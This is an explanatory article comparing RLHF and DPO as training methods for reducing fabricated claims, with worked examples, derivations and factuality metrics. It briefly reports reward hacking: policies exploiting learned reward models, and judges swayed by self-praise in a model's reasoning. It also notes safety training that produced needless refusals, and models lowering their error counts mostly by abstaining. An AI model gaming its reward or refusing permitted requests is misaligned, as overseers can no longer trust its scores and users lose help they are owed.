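# RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization compared as ways to reduce errors in language models

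## The two methods and the errors they are meant to reduce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both train a language model on judgments about which answers are better. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and DPO followed in May 2023 as a simpler method with the same goal. Both methods clearly change how a model responds to people. It is harder to establish whether either one reduces the number of false statements a model writes, partly because comparisons of the two tend to change several things at once, and partly because a model can make fewer errors without learning any new facts.

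### The stages of training

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. The base model already had the fact, and later training changed how the model used it.

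In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers, still by predicting the next token. Preference training follows. Each example pairs two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, so it also shows the model what to avoid, which imitation does not.

RLHF uses such preference pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well.

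DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It increases the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

Many developers now use DPO and reinforcement learning on the same model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. The model in the *Olmo 3* (2025) report, like OLMo 2, had preference tuning before reinforcement learning, though one experimental branch went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Lambert describes some more elaborate 2026 recipes, in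 which developers train several specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then use all of them to teach a single final model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. Developers comparing RLHF and DPO are therefore often asking what one stage adds to a long sequence.

### Names and differences

The names are slightly misleading. DPO learns from human preferences as much as RLHF does. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how it "directly fits the policy to human preference comparisons", where the "policy" is the language model being trained. Much of what people call RLHF, meanwhile, uses no human raters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variant in which another AI model picks the better answer. When a program checks answers against a known solution, no preferences are involved. For this reason, *Unpacking DPO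 and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "learning from preferences" instead of RLHF. In the narrow sense, RLHF means training a reward model on preferences from any source, then using reinforcement learning to optimize the policy against that model.

Underneath the names lie three separate choices.

One difference between the two methods is whether the reward is explicit. RLHF uses a reward model that can score any answer, including one that no rater ever saw. DPO's reward is implicit and depends on how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

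Another difference is where the answers come from. Online training scores answers that the model generates during training. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers that developers collected beforehand. That set may consist of on-policy data, meaning the model's own answers, but as training changes the model, they become less like the answers it would now generate.

Feedback can record which answer a rater preferred or whether an answer's claims agreed with evidence. This choice does not depend on the algorithm. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, including both offline and online methods. One is ordinary DPO, except that for fact-seeking prompts the answer treated as better is the one with the larger share of supported claims.

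Classic RLHF combines an explicit reward with online data, and classic DPO combines an implicit reward with offline data. Papers often label the two "online" and "offline" alignment, as *VRM* (2026) does, but these labels leave out the difference in reward. Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same starting model and preference data, but only their RLHF runs used a reward model and answers generated during training, so either difference could explain a gap between the results.

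The table compares five algorithms on these choices. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each sampled answer with other answers to the same prompt. Iterative DPO repeats DPO in rounds, each on new pairs from the current policy. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs.

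| Algorithm | Reward | Answers it trains on | Preference-based feedback | Fact-based feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Explicit | Online | Score from a reward model | Score from a fact check |
| GRPO | Explicit | Online | Score from a reward model | Score from a fact check |
| DPO | Implicit | Offline | Pairs ranked by raters | Pairs ranked by factual precision |
| Iterative DPO | Implicit | New in each round, fixed within it | Pairs ranked by raters | Pairs ranked by factual precision |
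| KTO | Implicit | Offline, sometimes renewed in rounds | Good or bad label from raters | Good or bad label from a factuality threshold |

The methods in these rows overlap. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO with two sampled answers per prompt is equivalent to online DPO.

### The errors

The main error at issue is fabrication, a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact. Most papers call it hallucination, but they disagree about what the word covers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by the source the model departs from. An "extrinsic" hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, such as a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts or goes beyond a text that the user supplied.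 In the paper's example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the document puts them. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true of the real Olympics but is still an error because it contradicts the document.

By the same definitions, some false answers are not hallucinations. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is outdated, but it matches the training data. The same is true when a model repeats a myth that appeared often in its training data. This distinction helps in finding the cause of an error, but most of the measures below don't capture it, because they check answers against an outside source and mark the outdated answer as wrong.

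Models that use software tools can also invent tool calls. A tool call names an outside function and fills in its arguments. In Lambert's sample set of tools, one function finds a film's ID number and another returns showtimes for that ID. A model that skips the search and invents an ID makes the same kind of error as one that invents a birthplace. Evaluators can often catch this automatically, by checking for an exact match of the function name and arguments or by running the task to see whether it succeeds.

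Reducing harmful answers can increase needless refusals, since a model can avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request. *A Survey of Large Language Models* reports that typical RLHF produced answers that were harmless but somewhat less helpful. Ivison and colleagues therefore used both ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text, and XSTest, which contains innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Refusal on safety grounds differs from abstention, where the model declines because it does not know the answer.

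### How evaluators count errors

To count fabrications in a long answer, evaluators break it into pieces. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which was built around biographies, splits an answer into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each. The answer's factual precision is the share of those facts supported by a chosen source, here Wikipedia. The model's score is the average precision over the prompts it answered.

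Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that much of a normal answer is not checkable at all. Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, keeps the time and place attached to each event, and looks for evidence with Google Search. It also charges for saying too little. If an answer contains *n* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

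where *P* is precision, *R* is recall, and *K* is a target number of claims, usually a median over the answers of all the models under test. If *S* is zero, so is the score. Amatya and colleagues call *S* the detail level. The measure remains in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it as its main metric, with GPT-5 doing the work.

Suppose a model, asked about Ada Lovelace, writes: "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician. She was born in London in 1815. She wrote notes on the Analytical Engine. She studied at Cambridge. She died in Paris in 1852. Her mind was a lighthouse." Lovelace did not study at Cambridge, and she died in London. A hand scoring might go like this:

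| Part of the answer | FActScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| English mathematician | 1 of 1 supported | Supported |
| Born in London in 1815 | 2 of 2 supported | Supported |
| Notes on the Analytical Engine | 1 of 1 supported | Supported |
| Studied at Cambridge | 0 of 1 supported | Unsupported |
| Died in Paris in 1852 | 1 of 2 supported | Unsupported |
| Mind was a lighthouse | 0 of 1 supported | Skipped |
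| Precision | 5 of 8, or 62.5% | 3 of 5, or 60% |

With *K* set at 6, recall is 3/6 and the VeriScore is about 0.55. Cutting the answer to its first sentence raises precision to 100% on both measures but lowers recall to 1/6 and the VeriScore to about 0.29. If the model replies only that it does not know, FActScore leaves the prompt out of the average and VeriScore gives zero.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if search results either contradict it or leave it unsettled, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results contradicted only 9 and left 135 unsettled.

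Short questions are easier to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with a single answer each. A grader marks every response correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. Of the models tested, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini answered nearly the same share correctly, 8.6% and 8.1%, but GPT-4o mini was wrong on 90.5% of questions and o1-mini on 63.4%, because o1-mini declined far more often. Plain accuracy does not show this difference. It also favors guessing, because declining to answer and answering wrongly both score zero.

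*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests a narrower weakness, using 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for instance about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score, so the paper grades informativeness separately. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Those figures are out of date, and by 2025 Bang and colleagues considered the test saturated.

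Judge win rates measure preference, which is also what ordinary RLHF and DPO train on. In AlpacaEval, a language model acting as judge compares two answers to each prompt, one from the tested model and one from a fixed baseline model, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer. A model can raise its win rate with no change in its factual precision.

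### Three ways to make fewer false claims

A model can make fewer false claims by getting more answers right, writing less, or abstaining. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports all three in a single model, Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning with fact-based rewards.

On SimpleQA, the model's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% because it had mostly stopped answering. Its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

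On biographies, the share of accurate claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2% while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 5.2. These averages imply that a typical response went from about 12 false claims to 2.5, and from nearly 5 true claims to fewer than 3. Part of the drop came from the trained model declining roughly 30% of these prompts. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate than those near the start, so a model can also raise its share of accurate claims merely by stopping sooner.

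The results were more encouraging on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2% and wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. But the gain in correct answers accounts for only 7.5 of the 47 points by which wrong answers fell. The rest came from an increase in responses that were neither right nor wrong, such as "I don't know". The training data also included questions from TriviaQA's training set, so some of the gain in correct answers may come from practice on that kind of question.

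## How RLHF trains a model with a reward model

The idea of training a reward model on people's comparisons is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. A person can recognize a good backflip without being able to write a formula for one, but reinforcement learning needs far more scores than a person has time to give. The researchers therefore had raters compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a network to predict the raters' choices, and used its predictions as the reward. Training a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

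*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to improve summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general requests from OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts from a model that has been through SFT. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, so the reward model's 33,000 training prompts yielded many more than 33,000 comparisons.

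The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model whose last layer, which predicts the next token, gives way to one that outputs a single number. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule connecting two scores to a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, *r* the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

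$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt is "Where did Ada Lovelace die?" The reward model scores a correct answer, London, at 1.2 and a more polished but wrong answer, Paris, at 1.5. A rater chooses London. London's score is 0.3 lower, so the reward model gave that choice a 43% chance, and the loss is about 0.85. Training raises London's score and lowers Paris's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.57 here. If London had already led by 3 points, the adjustment would have been less than a tenth as large.

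The loss has no term for truth, so if the rater had preferred the polished, fabricated answer, training would have raised that answer's score.

Raters also disagree with one another, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Christiano and colleagues accounted for rater error in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Without that allowance, the formula implies that raters almost never make a mistake when one option is much better.

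### The penalized objective

The policy then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels; InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. The policy's parameters change so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (here the SFT model), and *D* is the set of prompts. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is what the logarithm comes to when averaged over the policy's answers. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses 0.23 points.

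Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since a high score for unfamiliar text may be unreliable. The objective has a closed-form solution, which DPO uses, but RLHF approaches it through repeated sampling and small updates.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for robots and games, and it became the standard way to make those updates in early RLHF. In a language model, each token counts as one action. PPO compares the token's probability under the policy being updated with its probability when the policy wrote the answer:

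$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The old policy in this ratio is only one batch out of date, whereas the reference model in the KL penalty dates from before preference training. PPO then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer turned out than expected at that point. A common value of ε is 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, making it more than 20% more probable earns nothing extra from that batch. If the advantage is negative, the incentive stops once the token is 20% less probable. The minimum means that clipping never hides a step in the wrong direction: a bad token that has become 30% more probable still counts in full.

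Schulman and colleagues used seven simulated robotics tasks to test what happens without the limit. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, training with clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and training without clipping scored −0.39. The robot policies were tiny networks, so the figures themselves do not carry over to language models.

The expected reward used to calculate the advantage comes from a value model, another network that predicts the final reward from the tokens written so far. This prediction matters because the reward model scores only complete answers. Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.9 after "Ada Lovelace died in" and 0.2 after "Paris". Training then penalizes mainly the false word for the drop of 0.7, rather than the whole answer. That would be very useful against fabrication, but only if the value model is accurate partway through an answer.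 *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, notes that giving a reward only at the last token may make this accuracy hard to achieve.

PPO is still used. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a paper on fabrication in models that read images, includes PPO runs with a separate value model and a correctness reward given at the final token.

### GRPO

DeepSeek's alternative in *DeepSeekMath* was to drop the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. For answer *i* in a group of *G*,

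$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question, but this example uses four to keep the arithmetic simple. The prompt asks where and when Lovelace died, and a program gives half a point for the correct place and half for the correct year. The average reward for the four answers is 0.375.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage before scaling | After dividing by the standard deviation |
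|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1852 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.51 |
| Paris, 1853 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| Bath, 1861 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| London, 1862 | 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.30 |

The last answer has the wrong year but still gets a positive advantage, because its reward of 0.5 is above the group's average. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so this update makes "1862" more probable along with "London". If the policy improves until the average passes 0.5, the same answer will start to lose probability. If all four answers had been equally wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the rewards would not have changed the policy.

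The DeepSeek team also tried scoring each reasoning step, which restores some of the lost detail, and found that this worked better than a single score at the end.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group whose rewards differ by hundredths of a point gets advantages as large as one whose rewards differ by whole points. The GRPO variant in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* therefore subtracts the mean but skips the division, so that some questions can count for more than others. GRPO otherwise keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. Lambert notes that standard GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

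### What this can do about errors

The policy writes the answers used in training, so its current mistakes appear among them, and a low score makes those mistakes less probable. *DeepSeekMath* offers some evidence that it helps both to sample from the current model and to penalize wrong answers. It compared two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate correct answers, one using answers sampled once at the start and the other using answers sampled afresh from the current model. The two performed about equally early in training, but fresh sampling later performed clearly better. Neither method penalized wrong answers. GRPO, which did, outperformed both, but it also used a reward model to grade answers by degree, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain.

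These updates all depend on the reward model's scores. If GRPO sampled only the two answers scored earlier, London at 1.2 and Paris at 1.5, their unscaled advantages would be −0.15 and +0.15, and the policy would become more likely to write the fabrication, Paris. An ordinary reward model doesn't look anything up, so it can mark down a false claim only if its pretraining and the raters' choices have enabled it to tell that claim from a true one. *DeepSeekMath* notes that all these algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps.

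The reward model can also become outdated as the policy changes during reinforcement learning. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were between answers from SFT models, with only some from models already trained by PPO, so the data might have contained few examples of new kinds of mistakes that emerged during reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The DeepSeek team tried retraining its reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

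Sampling is also limited to answers the model is able to write. After GRPO, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.7% of problems on the MATH benchmark, up from 46.8%. When the team drew many answers per problem, the most common answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one was right had not risen. Training had mostly made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve. The team suspected that its narrow set of questions and plain sampling were partly responsible, so this 2024 result may not hold for every setup. For factual questions, it suggests that RLHF is more likely to help when a model sometimes gives the right birthplace than when it never does.

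InstructGPT fabricated less than GPT-3, the model it started from. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should use only information from the input, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. But GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RLHF, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the reward model.

### Verifiers, rubrics and AI judges

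PPO and GRPO can use rewards from any source, and by 2025 laboratories were using several. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek describes training R1-Zero with GRPO, using rewards based on simple rules for accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team avoided a neural reward model because it had found that one "may suffer from reward hacking" at large scale. Training that uses a program or other check on the outcome is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

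As *RubricHub* (2026) points out, the main limitation of this method is that the task must have a clear right answer. Many requests don't have one. For these, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer.

Most recent recipes combine several sources of reward. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, uses rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and an AI judge whose rubric depends on whether the prompt has an objective answer. For tasks with a clear sequence of tool calls, the team annotated the correct calls and rewarded the model by a strict rule, which directly addresses the problem of invented calls. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), also combines sources and adds answers written by human experts as examples of good style, because training only on a model's own answers tended to produce verbose, formulaic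 prose.

Some newer judge models are still trained with a loss like the one above. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses verifiers where it can. Elsewhere, it uses a judge model trained with such a loss on preference pairs, which reasons about an answer and estimates its chance of beating a fixed reference answer. For research reports, a rubric judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The "partially satisfied" verdicts often disagreed with experts, so StepFun reduced the three verdicts to two.

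An AI judge can be misled too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge scores each prediction on five criteria. The Alibaba team first removes the model's reasoning, because any self-praise in it could raise the score. On part of the data, a program gives a right-or-wrong reward as a check against reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a more basic problem: medium-sized models often struggle to apply a complicated rubric. Its remedy is to train the judge first, using the median verdict of several stronger models as the right answer.

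In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it stopped using reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this method needs few human annotations and scores answers robustly. It may miss fabrications, though. If the policy has learned that Lovelace died in Paris, it may accept that claim when it grades its own answer, unless the rubric or outside evidence supplies the correct city.

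## How DPO removes the reward model, and when the results differ

The objective that RLHF maximizes has an exact solution, which other researchers had derived before DPO. This solution gives the best policy for a given reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged it to find a reward for which a given policy is best. This let them turn the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy.

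### From the penalized objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt *x*, RLHF maximizes the average of the reward minus the KL penalty. Dividing by −β gives an equivalent quantity to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Since *r*/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), it can move into the denominator of the fraction. The policy's probability for each answer then stands over the reference probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β). Those products do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, *Z*(*x*), makes them a proper distribution:

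$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y')/\beta)$$

In these terms, the quantity to minimize is the KL divergence of π from π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). *Z*(*x*) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*.

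The formula is hard to use directly because *Z*(*x*), the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The partition function is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the last term cancels. Putting the remaining term into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

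$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is an answer's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be put in this form by adding the same constant to every score for a prompt. Adding that constant changes neither the choices that the Bradley-Terry model predicts nor the best policy, so writing rewards this way loses almost no generality.

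Each DPO update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. As in training a reward model, each pair is weighted by the probability that the current rewards give to the wrong choice, but in DPO these rewards are implicit. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable.

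### An example with three answers

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to "Where did Ada Lovelace die?" The correct one is London, the fabricated one is Paris, and the last is "I don't know". With β at 0.5, the formula for π\* gives:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(*r*/β) | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
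| Paris | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.59 |
| I don't know | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

The products add up to 3.26, which is *Z*. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus β log *Z*, which is 0.59, so an answer gains probability only if its true reward is above 0.59. "I don't know" therefore becomes slightly less common, even though its reward is higher than the fabrication's.

DPO produces the same policy if raters compare all three answers many times and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They would prefer London to Paris 73% of the time, London to "I don't know" 62% of the time, and "I don't know" to Paris 62% of the time.

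Now suppose the dataset contains only comparisons between London and Paris. The loss then fixes the gap between those two implicit rewards at 1, and the gap fixes the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{London})}{\pi(\text{Paris})} = \frac{0.3}{0.5}\, e^{1/0.5} \approx 4.4$$

The training loss does not determine the probability of "I don't know". A policy with probabilities of 0.40, 0.09 and 0.51 has the same loss as the best policy, and so does one with 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, even though the second fabricates twice as often as the first.

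A reward model trained on the same comparisons has the same gap in its data. If it happened to score "I don't know" at 1.32, RLHF would also end at 0.40, 0.09 and 0.51. But in RLHF the policy generates "I don't know" during training, the reward model scores it, and the KL term penalizes any change in how often it appears. In DPO, its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to the other two answers.

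### Answers missing from the comparisons

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) formalized this weakness as a theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They proved that every policy PPO can produce using a reward model fitted to a set of comparisons also minimizes the DPO loss on that set, but that PPO cannot produce some of the policies that minimize this loss.

By the derivation above, the best policy for a reward model has implicit rewards equal to that model's scores, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. DPO is therefore no safer than RLHF from a badly fitted reward. If PPO can exploit an error in a reward model, the resulting policy is also a possible solution for DPO.

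For the other half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three answers and a single comparison:

| | Answer 1 (chosen) | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of answers 1 and 2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (*b*/*a*)^β). This loss is zero whenever *b* is zero and *a* is not, so answer 3 can take nearly all the probability. PPO cannot do this, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and answer 3's reference probability is zero.

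Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, because the function that produces their token probabilities makes each one positive, so the strict half of the theorem does not hold for them. When every reference probability is positive, any DPO solution with positive probabilities is the best policy for its own implicit reward, which is finite and fits the comparisons just as well. PPO with an unrestricted reward model could therefore reach the same policy.

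The difference that carries over is one of degree. Suppose answer 3 has a reference probability of one in a million. For RLHF with β at 0.5 to raise it to 0.9 and leave answer 1 at 0.1, the reward model would have to score answer 3 7.7 points above the chosen answer, which is possible but would take an extreme error. The DPO loss does not penalize this increase, because answer 3 is in no pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model, but the constraint may not restrain answers outside the data at all.

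Xu and colleagues also tested a toy problem that did not rely on the counterexample's zero. It had eight prompts and eight possible responses, and used small neural networks as the policy and reward model. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO still found the best policy, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty. This small problem shows that the effect can occur without zeros, but not how often it occurs in a language model, where related answers share parameters and training on some pairs affects many others.

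In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that using a fixed dataset moves DPO's target away from π\* in general. They show that the DPO loss differs from the loss on comparisons of the policy's own current answers, but two different losses can have the same minimum. If the data covers every pair of answers and the policy can match all the preferences, π\* minimizes both. In the three-answer example, comparing London with Paris ten times as often as the other pairs would not change the best fit. How often each pair appears starts to matter when some pairs are missing or the policy cannot fit all the preferences.

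### Limits of the policy and the reward model

Even with full coverage, the derivation assumes that the policy can represent π\*. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed the case where it can't. They assumed perfect optimization and unlimited comparisons sampled from the reference model, and judged each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

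| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The lower left case is the least obvious. With an accurate reward model, RLHF picks the best policy that the network can express. DPO picks the one that best predicts raters' choices, which may be a different policy. In the Lovelace example, suppose the network cannot change the 0.2 probability of "I don't know". RLHF ends with London at 0.653 and Paris at 0.147, while DPO, with unlimited comparisons of all three answers, ends with London at 0.643 and Paris at 0.157. DPO fits the comparison between London and Paris less accurately to reduce its errors on comparisons with "I don't know", which it can never fit exactly. The difference is small here, but more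 data would not remove it. Shi and colleagues prove that fresh pairs from the current policy may not remove it either.

In the upper right case, suppose the reward model is too small to have learned where Lovelace died and gives both cities the same score. PPO would then learn nothing from raters who chose London, while DPO could learn directly from their choice.

When both networks are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods again perform equally well, although DPO on fresh pairs can sometimes outperform both. Shi and colleagues found examples favoring each method when one network is more limited than the other, so knowing which network is larger isn't enough to predict which method will do better.

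The researchers checked these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better than DPO on fresh pairs. When they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, DPO did better. The results fit the theory, but the researchers imposed these limits on purpose, and it's hard to know which case applies to a large modern model.

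For the two methods to agree, the optimizer must also reach the optimum, as an earlier result shows. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, and DPO earned more reward than PPO at any given KL divergence from the reference model. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which can't fully account for the gap because PPO also earned less than DPO when Rafailov and colleagues gave it the true reward, so PPO must have stopped short of the optimum.

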